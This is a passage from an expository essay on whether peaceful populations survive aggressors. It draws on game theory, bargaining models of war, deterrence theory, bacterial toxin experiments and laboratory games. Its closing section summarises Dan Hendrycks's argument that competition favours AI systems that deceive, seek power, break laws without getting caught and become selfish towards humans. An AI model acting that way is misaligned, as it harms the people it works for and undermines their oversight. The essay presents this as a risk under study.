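An important exception is exploiters who can recognise each other, because they can cooperate among themselves and exploit everybody else. In Adami and Hintze's example, such exploiters beat constant defectors once they exceed 20% of the population. If their opponents also learn to tell friend from stranger, the threshold rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived because others can imitate the signal that exploiters use to recognise each other. That is plausible for genes, but armies have long used uniforms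 and passwords to recognise their own side.

Recognition can also protect the peaceful. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies and found that those best at resisting invasion used a handshake, a sequence of moves that identified their own side.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what replaces the extortioners. They simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortion strategies and evolved within the family of strategies that Press and Dyson had described. The populations moved towards generous strategies, which are almost the mirror image of extortion. If a match falls short of full cooperation, the generous player takes the larger share of the loss.

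In a population of 100, a generous strategy resists every possible newcomer only if the opponent loses at least 0.51 points for each point the generous player loses. If the opponent loses less, the strategy can be exploited. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed any strategy based on the previous round, populations still spent over 100 times longer near the generous strategies that resist every newcomer than expected by chance.

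The result fails in very small populations. With only two players, each competes only with the other, so all that counts is outscoring the opponent. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion also has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, and gives the example of a host species enslaving the microbes that live inside it. This second exception matters more for the pessimistic argument than any of the reassuring results. Extortioners fail within a single population because they have to deal with one another. When one people exacts tribute from another, its members may never have to extort each other, which would remove the main check on extortion. The victims can still refuse, as tit-for-tat does, if they can bear the losses.

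### Neighbours and networks

Clusters form naturally when individuals deal mostly with neighbours and their offspring settle nearby. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, asked whether clustering could protect even unconditional cooperators, who have no memory and never retaliate. In their model everyone has k neighbours. For each neighbour, a cooperator gives up c units of payoff and the neighbour gains b, while a defector gives up nothing. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and the more successful ones have a better chance.

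They found that selection favours cooperators if b/c is greater than k. With four neighbours, the help must be worth more than four times what the helper gives up. This is because a cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a competing defector has. That extra neighbour is worth b, while the cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it does better than the defector if b exceeds ck. "Favours" here means only that a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is better than luck alone would give it, which is 1% for 100 individuals.

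The rule changes with how individuals replace each other. If they imitate successful neighbours and nobody dies, b/c has to exceed k + 2. If a successful individual reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, cooperators are never favoured, however large the benefit. The contest is then between a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator still has its extra cooperating neighbour, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive the same help and only the cooperator gives any.

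Living in clusters protects unconditional cooperators from cheats who wait for land to fall empty, but not from cheats who push out living neighbours, which is much closer to conquest. The rule also applies only when the game has a small effect on survival, and an invasion would have a large one.

In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, individuals can change their partners as well as their strategies, so cooperators can leave defectors. Traders can switch partners fairly easily, but a farming people can't choose its neighbors.

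### When the first blow is the last

In most of these models, defecting means failing to help, a mild form of aggression. Requejo-Martínez distinguishes free-riders, who accept benefits and give none, from parasites, who gain by harming others, and argues that the two create different dilemmas.

Cetin and Bingol (2018), in *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, modelled harm more realistically by making some payoffs negative. Their 100 simulated agents could refuse to play anyone they remembered as a defector. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents with good memories died out and defectors took over, because agents never lost points by playing a defector, and refusing meant giving up a possible gain. When victims of defection lost a moderate number of points, good memory spread and protected cooperation, but defectors took over again when the losses became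 extreme.

Even there, a victim stayed in the game until the end of its generation. Axelrod stated that in the standard game no player can eliminate the other or run away. This assumption rules out two of Schmookler's four outcomes, destruction and flight. Tit-for-tat depends on it, because it lets a defector score 5 points in the first round and can retaliate only if it is still in the game for the second.

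Suppose that, in the worked example, every attack has a chance k of permanently destroying the victim, after which the attacker moves on to another tit-for-tat player who has never met it. The attacker gets 5 in the first round. In each of the nine further rounds it can expect, it gets 1 if the previous victim survived and 5 if it has moved on to a new one. Its total is 14 + 36k, which beats the 30 that peaceful players get from each other once k exceeds 4/9, so tit-for-tat can withstand an attacker who sometimes destroys its victims but not one who succeeds about half the time. An attacker who always succeeds gets 50, the same as it would get from players who never retaliate.

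The other assumption is that partners expect to meet again. Axelrod found an example in the trenches of the First World War, where small units faced each other for long periods and often avoided doing much harm as long as the other side did the same. French soldiers in one sector fired two shots for every one that came over, but never fired first. The expectation of meeting again can collapse, especially when one side is weak. Neighbours have less reason to honour their dealings with a people that looks unlikely to survive, and even its friends may stop cooperating. Axelrod cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because his prospects looked hopeless.

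The attacker who moves from victim to victim also relies on each new victim not knowing what happened to the last. If the remaining tit-for-tat players treated an attack on one of them as an attack on all, the attacker would collect its 5 points only once and its total would return to 14, even if it destroyed every victim. The Melians' warning to Athens used the same idea, but such a threat works only if the other neutral states act on it.

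## Models of deterrence between groups

Athens offered Melos terms before attacking it. Aggressors often do this, because even a war they expect to win will bring them losses. The models in the last two sections mostly leave out this kind of bargaining, but the political scientist James Fearon made it the centre of his theory. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he pointed out that if both sides know a war will destroy lives and property, some settlement should leave each of them better off than fighting would. Explaining war well therefore requires identifying what stops them from reaching that settlement.

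### What a likely winner will settle for

Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and whoever wins, A suffers losses of c<sub>A</sub> and B suffers losses of c<sub>B</sub>. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose A, an aggressor, would win a war over territory worth 1 with probability 0.7, and the war would do 0.2 of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.9 is better for both than war. If A already holds half the territory or more, it has no reason to attack, even though it would probably win. If it holds less, it can demand more, and B would do better to agree than to fight. This peace can be very unequal, since B might keep only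 a little over a tenth of the territory.

In the model, deterrence works by raising A's losses from war, which improves B's position even if B is no more likely to win. If B could raise those losses from 0.2 to 0.5, A would settle for as little as 0.2 of the territory.

Fearon's result requires that the territory can be divided and that neither side likes all-or-nothing gambles. It also requires that fighting itself leaves both sides worse off, which is not true of the people in Hobbes who enjoy conquest. If A's pleasure in fighting is greater than the harm fighting does to B, no division will satisfy both.

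Even two sides that dislike war may misjudge each other. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. An aggressor can likewise attack a well-defended people because it underestimates their strength. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that the conditions in Fearon's theory are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

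### Concessions that strengthen the aggressor

If A's chance of winning rises to 0.95, the least A will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Fighting is now worth −0.15 to B, so B would do better to hand over everything than to go to war. B may have caused this change itself by giving up land to keep the peace. Land supports soldiers, so giving it up makes the next demand harder to refuse.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out where this process ends. In each period of his model, A takes whatever share of the land it likes, and B either accepts or goes to war. The odds of winning depend on how much land each side held in the previous period.

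In the simplest case, A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. A then takes a slice in every period, just small enough that B would rather lose it than fight. Suppose a war would cost B 0.2 of the territory's long-run value, and each period counts for 10% less than the one before. Each slice is 2% of the territory, so if A starts with half, it takes the rest in 25 periods without a war.

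The outcome is different if extra land has less effect on the odds of winning, as when good defensive ground lets a small people hold off a large one. Suppose a side with 70% of the land would win only 60% of the time. Each concession then reduces B's land faster than it reduces B's chance of winning, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with what B has left, and A eventually has to stop. With these odds, A's share settles at 1/2 + 2c, where c is the harm war would do to B. B therefore gives up more land when war would hurt it more. A stops at 54% if c is 0.02 and at 90% if c is 0.2.

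If extra land has a large effect on the odds, so that a side with 70% of the land wins 90% of wars, the side that starts out larger eliminates the other or nearly does. Fearon found that these patterns hardly depend on who makes the offers, with one exception. When the smaller side makes the demands, it always keeps some land, because at some point its territory is too small to be worth a war.

Taking territory slice by slice works only if each slice can be small. A river or a mountain range can make a single concession so valuable militarily that the defender may prefer to fight at once. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. War followed, though both sides had clearly wished to avoid it.

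### Promises nobody can enforce

Stalin might have promised to ask for nothing else, but no one could have held him to it. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some agreement to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

A commitment problem can lead even a defender to attack first. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.3, but from the next period onwards its chance will be 0.7. As before, each side loses 0.2 by fighting, and the current period makes up a tenth of the value of the whole future. If B starts a preventive war now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If it keeps the peace, it can expect at most 0.19. Holding the whole territory this period would give it 0.1, and after that A will be strong enough to leave B only a tenth, which adds 0.09.

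Both would be better off if A promised to let B keep 0.6 forever, but B knows that A could take 0.9 once A is stronger. B therefore fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if nobody ever attacks it. The calculation supports Hobbes's case for anticipation without requiring either side to misunderstand the other.

Whether B does better by attacking depends on how fast the change is. If A's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.35, B could get about 0.505 by waiting, slightly more than by attacking. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of preventive wars, wars over strategic territory and wars that begin because it is better to strike first. A rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away part of its new strength. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains.

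The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will now hold back only if it gets at least 0.75 of the territory, and B only if it gets at least 0.35. These shares add up to more than the whole territory, so no division gives both sides enough to hold back.

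If A is sure that B will never strike first, however, an agreement has to meet only A's demand. A reputation for peacefulness would then make an agreement possible, although B could keep no more than a quarter. Fearon doubts that the extreme case is common. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of surprise leaves fewer workable agreements and so makes other causes of war more dangerous.

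### When defence looks like attack

A people that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines a security dilemma as a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, whatever the British intended.

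Defence can also keep expanding. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect "the gateways of India", and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for defence are also useful for attack. The combinations look like this:

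| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| The same arms serve for both | States that want no more territory still behave like aggressors | Arming causes some alarm, but everyone can be fairly safe |
| Defensive arms are distinct | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states can be safe without threatening anyone |

He thinks most of history has been closest to the top right. Fortifications usually made defence easier, but states backed them with armies and mobile guns that could also support an attack.

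The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. Fearon objects that one state's fear of another's weapons doesn't explain why the two cannot strike a bargain that avoids the damage of fighting. The theory needs something more to explain war, such as a commitment problem or a serious misjudgement. States can also underestimate a threat. According to Jervis, the British were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany in the 1930s that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

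### Threats that an attacker will believe

B's ability to make war damaging for A protects B only if A expects B to use it. Once an attack has begun, B may lose less by giving in than by fighting, just as a retaliator did when facing a much stronger hawk. The economist Thomas Schelling spent much of his career on this problem.

The threat a peaceful people most needs to make, that it will defend its homeland, is also the easiest to believe. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that people expect armies to do this even when it is hopeless. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first carefully calculated whether it was worth it. Promises to fight for somebody else are much harder to believe. Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, though no one doubted that they would defend California. This is a weakness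 of outside protection, and of any league of neutrals like the one the Melians hoped Athens would fear.

When an attacker doubts a defender's threat to fight, the defender can remove its own alternatives. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to assume it will fight. Xenophon, a Greek commander, placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine for this reason. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists two other methods: changing one's own future payoffs and manipulating risk. He also shows that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the defender more than the attacker.

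Reputation is one way to change future payoffs. A leader who has publicly sworn never to yield will lose reputation by yielding later. Schelling (1980) adds an older device, in which two sides that don't trust each other exchange hostages so that both have something to lose.

A group can deter attacks without ever attacking first. Schelling argues that deterrence often depends on giving up the initiative, so that the other side has to make the awful decision to start a clash. His *The Diplomacy of Violence* also argues that the power to hurt, unlike brute force, succeeds mostly while it is held back.

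A people with a long record of peace has never shown what it would do if attacked, so it may look like an easy target even if it has good weapons. Schelling retells a story by Joseph Conrad about a chemist who carries explosives, which protect him only because the London police believe he would set them off. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight wars they expect to lose partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Gaining credibility this way does a nation serious harm, and a people that has renounced force altogether can't do it.

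### Generous at home, hostile abroad

The models so far treat A and B as single players, but a group can carry out a threat only if some of its members are willing to die for it. Each member would be safer letting others fight. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) offers an evolutionary explanation of why people fight anyway. In its model, willingness to fight for one's own group evolves together with hostility to outsiders, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that defence can be peaceful.

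The model simulated 20 groups of 26 people. Each person was either altruistic, meaning they helped the whole group at a loss to themselves, or not altruistic. Each was also either tolerant of outsiders or parochial, meaning hostile to them. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only people who were both parochial and altruistic fought.

In each generation the groups met in pairs. A meeting was more likely to turn hostile the more parochial people there were, and war was more likely when one side had a larger share of fighters. A war killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side won, some of the losing group's other members died too, and the winners' offspring replaced the dead.

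Within a group, altruists and parochial people both had fewer offspring than tolerant, selfish people. Neither altruism nor parochialism would have lasted alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many fighters replaced groups with few.

The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were fighters and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds were fighters and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch either way, and the change to the warlike state could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the estimate for early humans that Choi and Bowles used for comparison.

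People who were both generous and tolerant stayed rare in both states, which supports a pessimistic answer. The peaceful state consisted mainly of people who got on with outsiders but did nothing for their own group. However, the warlike state was no more permanent than the peaceful one. Wars were also most frequent when 40 to 70% of people were fighters, and became less frequent above that because evenly matched groups left each other alone. This is deterrence, but between hostile groups rather than peaceful ones.

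The effect weakens when groups are larger or people move between them more often, since both make the groups more alike. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They show only that such genes could have evolved together, and they accept that teaching can override hostility to outsiders.

A more serious objection is that Choi and Bowles left out people who trade with peaceful outsiders and fight only in defence. The tolerant altruists in their simulation make sacrifices for their group but never fight for it, even when another group attacks. The simulation therefore can't show that courage in war requires hostility to strangers, because Choi and Bowles assumed this from the start. It's hard to guess how people who fight only in defence would do. They would keep the benefits of peaceful dealings and might deter attacks, but they would never gain land by starting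 a war, which is how the simulation's fighters spread.

### Does readiness to fight end a peaceful disposition?

Schmookler's view that self-defence becomes a kind of surrender holds for a conditionally peaceful people only if arming for defence tends to turn it into an attacker. In the models, this can happen when a defender starts a preventive war against a rising neighbour, strikes first because waiting is too dangerous, or seizes one buffer zone after another, as Balfour described. According to Jervis, the French government in 1799 wanted only to keep what the Revolution had won, but believed it could do so only by attacking. To its neighbours, this was no different from an attack motivated by greed.

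But each of these paths needs particular conditions, such as a rapid shift in power or weapons that favour the attacker. Without those conditions, readiness to fight gives a people no new reason to attack. Schmookler's claim is too general because he treats a change that happens under some conditions as inherent to self-defence.

Some kinds of defence are also difficult to use for attack. Jervis mentions fortresses, fixed guns and citizen militias, whose members serve for short periods and may be unwilling to fight abroad. He adds that an army that believes only defensive wars are just would fight badly, if at all, in a war of conquest. In that case, the soldiers' peaceful disposition helps make the army safe for its neighbours. Alliances of equals are also better suited to defence, since fear of a common enemy holds them together better than the hope of sharing conquests.

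Deterrence by retaliation is harder to reconcile with peacefulness than defence behind walls. It requires both weapons that can reach the enemy's homeland, which may alarm the neighbours, and the will to use them. Schelling says that countries make commitments partly to acquire the intentions they announce. A people that threatens to destroy its attacker's cities has to become willing to do it, or at least seem willing. It may never strike first, but many people would hesitate to call it peaceful in any fuller sense.

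A population that never uses violence can still make some threats. Schelling notes that Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying down on the tracks. Once they could no longer get out of the way in time, only the driver could prevent their deaths. This worked only if the driver was unwilling to kill them. Jervis counts passive resistance as the most extreme form of purely defensive force, because it can frustrate an invader but is very hard to use for invading another country. It should work best against a conqueror who needs the population's labour or taxes, which people can withhold. A conqueror who wants the land without its people loses little when they refuse to cooperate.

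## Laboratory contests between microbes and between people

Some bacteria attack in a way that passive resistance could not stop. Certain strains of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, release a toxin called colicin that kills closely related bacteria, leaving more food and space for the strain that made it. Biologists can grow such a strain beside a harmless one and count both daily for dozens of generations. Bacteria have no intentions, so a "peaceful" strain here is one that makes no toxin.

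A poisoner cell releases its toxin, colicin, by bursting, so it dies in the attack. Only about 3% of the cells do this, but the others still carry the genes for the toxin and for immunity to it, and the whole strain grows more slowly than its victims. Poisoners therefore spread only if they gain more from the killing than they lose through slow growth.

### When poisoning pays

*Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria* (Chao and Levin, 1981) showed that whether toxin-producing bacteria gain on bacteria sensitive to the toxin depends on where they live. In liquid culture, the toxin producers gained only if they started at more than about 2% of the population. In soft agar, a jelly that holds each colony in place, they gained even when they started as one cell in a million.

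The difference comes from which bacteria get the food that the dead ones would have eaten. In a liquid, everything mixes, so the surviving sensitive cells get as much of this food as the toxin producers do, and the sensitive cells grow faster. In agar, a colony of toxin producers kills the sensitive cells around it and gets all the food in the cleared area.

Clustering helps the aggressors in these microbial contests, because killing a neighbour frees resources for the killer's relatives. In the models of repeated dealings, clustering helped reciprocators and not defectors. A rare aggressor can transform the whole population in agar, as Schmookler's fourth premise requires, but not in a flask.

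Bisesi, Chacón and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study when producing toxin gives bacteria the greatest advantage, in *Selection for toxin production in spatially structured environments increases with growth rate*. The simulations started with 80% sensitive bacteria, 10% poisoners and 10% bacteria that were immune but made no toxin. When the bacteria stayed in place, poisoners did better if all three types grew faster, because fast growers eat the food around them before it can spread to distant colonies. A comparison of real bacterial genomes was consistent with this prediction.

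### Victims that become immune

The sensitive bacteria sometimes become resistant. In *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance evolution*, Libberton, Horsburgh and Brockhurst (2015) introduced toxin-making *Staphylococcus epidermidis* into populations of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Both species live in the human nose. The researchers moved the bacteria to fresh plates every day for a week. *S. epidermidis* spread when they preserved the arrangement of the colonies at each transfer, but never when they mixed the bacteria.

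Even on the undisturbed plates, the toxin-making attackers did not completely displace the residents. *S. aureus* evolved resistance to the more powerful of two attacking strains within seven days when there was initially one attacker for every ten or hundred residents, but not when there was only one per thousand. Some attackers were also making stronger toxins by the end of the week.

These bacteria survived through immunity rather than by making a toxin of their own. (*S. aureus* causes serious infections in people, so it is peaceful only in this narrow sense.) Schmookler would instead expect survivors to have become more like their attackers. Toxins can also protect the strain that makes them. When Libberton and colleagues reversed the roles, resident populations that made toxin kept newcomers out better than those that didn't.

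### Rock, paper, scissors

Without resistance, the sensitive strain has little hope in close quarters. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, mixed sensitive *E. coli* with poisoners in five trials, and the sensitive strain died out every time. Adding a resistant strain changes the contest. Resistant cells have lost or altered the surface proteins through which colicin enters. The same proteins take in nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones, though still faster than poisoners. Each strain can then displace one of the others:

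| Strain | Displaces | How |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Sensitive | Kills it |
| Sensitive | Resistant | Outgrows it |
| Resistant | Poisoner | Outgrows it and ignores the toxin |

The resistant strain never attacks and never hits back, so it is closest to a people that relies entirely on walls.

In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. In shaken flasks, the poisoners killed off the sensitive strain and the resistant strain outgrew the poisoners, leaving only the resistant strain. On undisturbed plates all three survived. Poisoners spread into sensitive patches while the resistant strain spread into the poisoners' patches, so no strain kept its gains for long. When the researchers scrambled the plates at every transfer, only the resistant strain survived, as in the flasks. In *Spatial structure* (2026), Bäcker, Doekes and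 colleagues still use this experiment to illustrate how much the arrangement of microbes affects which survive.

In the flasks, the resistant strain therefore did better than the aggressor, but the sensitive strain died out. To survive, the sensitive strain needed both the undisturbed plate and the resistant strain, which kept the poison-producing aggressor in check. This is a form of outside protection, although the resistant strain gains nothing from it and slowly loses ground to the sensitive strain.

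Yale researchers later repeated the contest inside mice. They housed the mice three to a cage, with one strain in each animal, and let the bacteria pass between cagemates. In an experiment with 12 cages and one type of colicin, strains replaced one another about a hundred times in 12 weeks. The colicin-producing strain had disappeared from all but two cages by the seventh week and did not take over any cage. The sensitive strain held on in some cages, and the resistant strain won in others. With a second type of colicin, the resistant strain came to dominate in every mouse. Wild populations, which are larger and more divided than a cage of three mice, do contain all three types.

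Starting numbers also affect whether the sensitive strain survives. Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014), in *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, put droplets of the three strains on agar and let them spread for 48 hours. When the strains started in equal numbers, the sensitive strain disappeared from the advancing edge, leaving the other two. When the toxin-producing strain started with a tenth as many cells as each of the others, all three reached the edge. Their simulations suggest that thick bands of resistant cells shielded some sensitive cells from the toxin. However, all three strains coexisted in only 24% of the simulated colonies that started with this mixture.

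### Survival of the weakest

Theorists have found that in cycles like this one, the weakest of the three competitors is often the last one left. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) models three species in which A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A. Suppose A is the weakest, displacing B at a rate of 0.2, while the other two displace their competitors at a rate of 0.4. The three balance when A and B each make up 40% of the population and C makes up 20%. Because A displaces B slowly, B stays plentiful and keeps down C, the only species that threatens A.

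In a finite population this balance doesn't last. The species' shares swing around it, and chance widens the swings until one species dies out. C is most likely to die out first, leaving A to win slowly against B, without opposition. Berr and colleagues showed that the weakest species' chance of surviving approaches certainty as the population grows, even if it is only slightly weaker than its rivals. The weakest species already usually survives in populations of more than about 100. Below about 20, the most likely survivor is the species least often involved in contests.

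The "weakest" species here is the one that displaces its victim most slowly, which need not be the most defenceless one. In the 2002 flasks, according to Berr and colleagues, it was the resistant strain, which no poison could hurt. The defenceless strain died first, within about a day, so the flasks hardly test a theory about long cycles.

Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*. They engineered three strains of *E. coli* that each made a different toxin and were immune to one of the other two. In two-way contests, the strongest strain eliminated its opponent in under five days, the middle one took six and the weakest took seven. When all three shared a plate, the weakest usually won.

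The weakest strain might have won because it was weak or because it attacked the strongest. To find out which, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes to reverse the cycle. A different strain now attacked the strongest, but the weakest won again. Its weakness had let the strain it attacked grow and wipe out the third.

All three strains produced toxins, so the experiment shows that a weak aggressor can outlast stronger ones, but it doesn't show that a peaceful strain can. The weakest strain also did not always win. On one plate, all three strains survived for the full 30 days. In the accompanying simulations, the middle strain usually won if its toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest strain's. The strongest strain won only when the researchers started it in the centre of a set of rings, where the middle strain shielded it from its enemy.

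The rule also depends on there being three competitors. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a more general version, in which the species least likely to survive is the one eaten by the weakest species' prey. With three species, that is the weakest one's predator. With four, it is the species that would have kept that predator in check, so its loss hurts the weakest. To apply survival of the weakest to nations, one would first have to show that they form a ring of exactly three, which they very rarely do.

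### Restraint and retaliation in bacteria

The same cycle can favour restraint. A resistant strain that grows faster displaces the poisoners faster, but this allows the sensitive strain to spread and displace the resistant one. Nahum and colleagues let all three strains evolve together across many small wells. When bacteria could move only between neighbouring wells, the resistant strain evolved to be a weaker competitor than when it evolved alone or could move anywhere. Fast growers still won within a patch, but simulations suggested that patches full of them were more likely to die out. Restraint here meant competing less fiercely against an aggressor, which is not quite the same as being peaceful.

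Some strains also come close to retaliation. *The Weak Shall Inherit* describes contests in which a strain making colicin A beat two strains whose toxins seemed more potent. The researchers suggest that the enemy's toxin triggered extra production of colicin A, while colicin A had no such effect on the enemy. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* describes a similar mechanism. Colicin A producers eliminated another toxin-making strain whether the researchers mixed the two or printed them side by side. The rival's toxin damages DNA, which switches on colicin A production. Colicin A producers release some toxin even when nothing attacks them, so they aren't conditionally peaceful, but they show that an attacker can lose by provoking a much stronger response.

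### Stealing without a government

A bacterium keeps its strain's strategy unless it mutates, but people can decide to arm themselves, move or stop stealing. Experimenters have tried to find out when people make these choices.

In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, the economists Powell and Wilson (2008) created a laboratory version of Hobbes's state of nature to measure how efficient an economy people could achieve in it. They also tested the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that everyone would agree to a social contract against theft. Unanimity is a demanding standard because a single successful thief could prevent it by refusing.

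A later experiment gave participants a resource that they could use to earn money, to plunder others or to protect themselves from plunder. Some of them could also form groups and pool what they had. These groups didn't produce more cooperation and may have made conflict worse, so people who can combine for defence evidently don't always limit themselves to defence.

Poverty can also turn people into aggressors. Psychologists ran four experiments in which a total of 1,000 British and American adults could cooperate with or steal from each other, and falling below a certain level of resources was disastrous. People below that level stole more, even when stealing lost them money on average. People trusted each other less in groups with more of these desperate players, mainly because more people had been robbed. Aggression in this game came from circumstances rather than from a fixed type of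 person, and it spread even though it wasn't profitable, which is a problem for the premise that aggressors profit.

No one in these games could die or lose the ability to play, so the games can't show whether thieves would eventually eliminate honest people. They show how quickly ordinary people start to steal and how much their neighbours' trust suffers. These results are more relevant to whether peaceful behaviour survives than to whether a peaceful population does.

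### Attackers and defenders

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict*, studied attack and defence directly. They divided 276 participants into groups of three and paired each attacking group with a defending one. Everybody received some money and privately chose how much to spend on fighting. They lost what they spent regardless of the outcome. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, people on both sides kept whatever they hadn't spent.

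Defenders survived about 70% of the attacks. They spent more than the attackers and coordinated better. This was probably because a defender who held back risked losing everything, while an attacker who held back kept the money and could still share in any winnings. De Dreu and colleagues found similarly low success rates for attackers in records of group-hunting predators, hostile company takeovers and wars between states.

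Attackers could improve their odds by organising. Their success rate doubled when group members made decisions one after another instead of all at once. Letting group members punish each other increased spending on attack more than on defence, but did not change how often attacks succeeded.

The researchers assigned the roles, so the experiment separates defence from peacefulness cleanly. The defenders had no way to attack, but they weren't gentler people than the attackers. They did well even though they couldn't punish anyone for attacking them.

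The defenders in the experiment had a 70% survival rate, but they got new money each round, so a defeat cost them only one round's earnings. If a single defeat were fatal, as it was for Melos, a group with a 70% chance of surviving each attack would have about a 17% chance of surviving five and less than a 3% chance of surviving ten. Whether a good defence preserves a people therefore depends on how often others attack them and whether they can recover from losing.

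### Moving to where cheats are punished

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, had 84 people play a game for 30 rounds. In each round, participants chose one of two groups and then decided how much money to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members, whether or not they had contributed. Only members of one group could then pay to reward or punish each other, and each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

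Suppose a group has eight members with 20 units each. A member who contributes all 20 gets back a fifth, or 4 units, from their own contribution, so keeping the money leaves them 16 units better off. If the other seven each spend one unit to punish a member who keeps the money, that member loses 21 units and would have done better to contribute. Each punisher spends little, but the punishment works only if enough members take part.

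At first only about a third of the participants chose the group with punishment. By the end more than 90% chose it, and they contributed nearly everything they had. In the group without punishment, contributions collapsed and almost everybody left. People who moved usually began contributing much more, including many who had contributed nothing.

This is the clearest laboratory evidence that conditional cooperation can beat unconditional cooperation when the two compete for members. Contributors who couldn't punish had no defence against free riders, much like unconditional cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the exploitation was mild compared with conquest, and neither group could attack the other. The group without punishment disappeared only because its members moved to the other group.

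The losers in this contest changed, as they must under Schmookler's third premise, but from cheats into contributors. They could do so because the successful group accepted anyone who wanted to join on the same terms as its existing members, whereas Athens did not offer Melos equal membership.

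## Populations of AI agents with peaceful and aggressive instructions

The people in the laboratory experiments arrived with their own dispositions, and the researchers could run each group only once. AI agents are easier to control because researchers can tell one to be aggressive and another to be cooperative, make as many copies as they like, and repeat the same contest hundreds of times. Most of these agents run on language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. How the agents behave also matters in itself, because companies have begun to let them negotiate and trade, and some researchers fear that competition will make them selfish.

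### Wild or domesticated

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition should favour AI systems that deceive, seek power and have weak moral limits. Natural selection can happen without genes, in any population whose members differ, whose new members resemble earlier ones, and whose differences affect how fast each kind spreads. Hendrycks argued that AI development meets all three conditions, since companies build many systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally get better results for its owner.

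Hendrycks predicts that AI systems will be selfish towards humans, as one species is towards another, but thinks they may well cooperate among themselves. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and once AI systems do everything better than people, they will gain little from dealing with people. Humanity would then be in the position of Schmookler's defeated tribes, though because it is weaker and not because it is peaceful.

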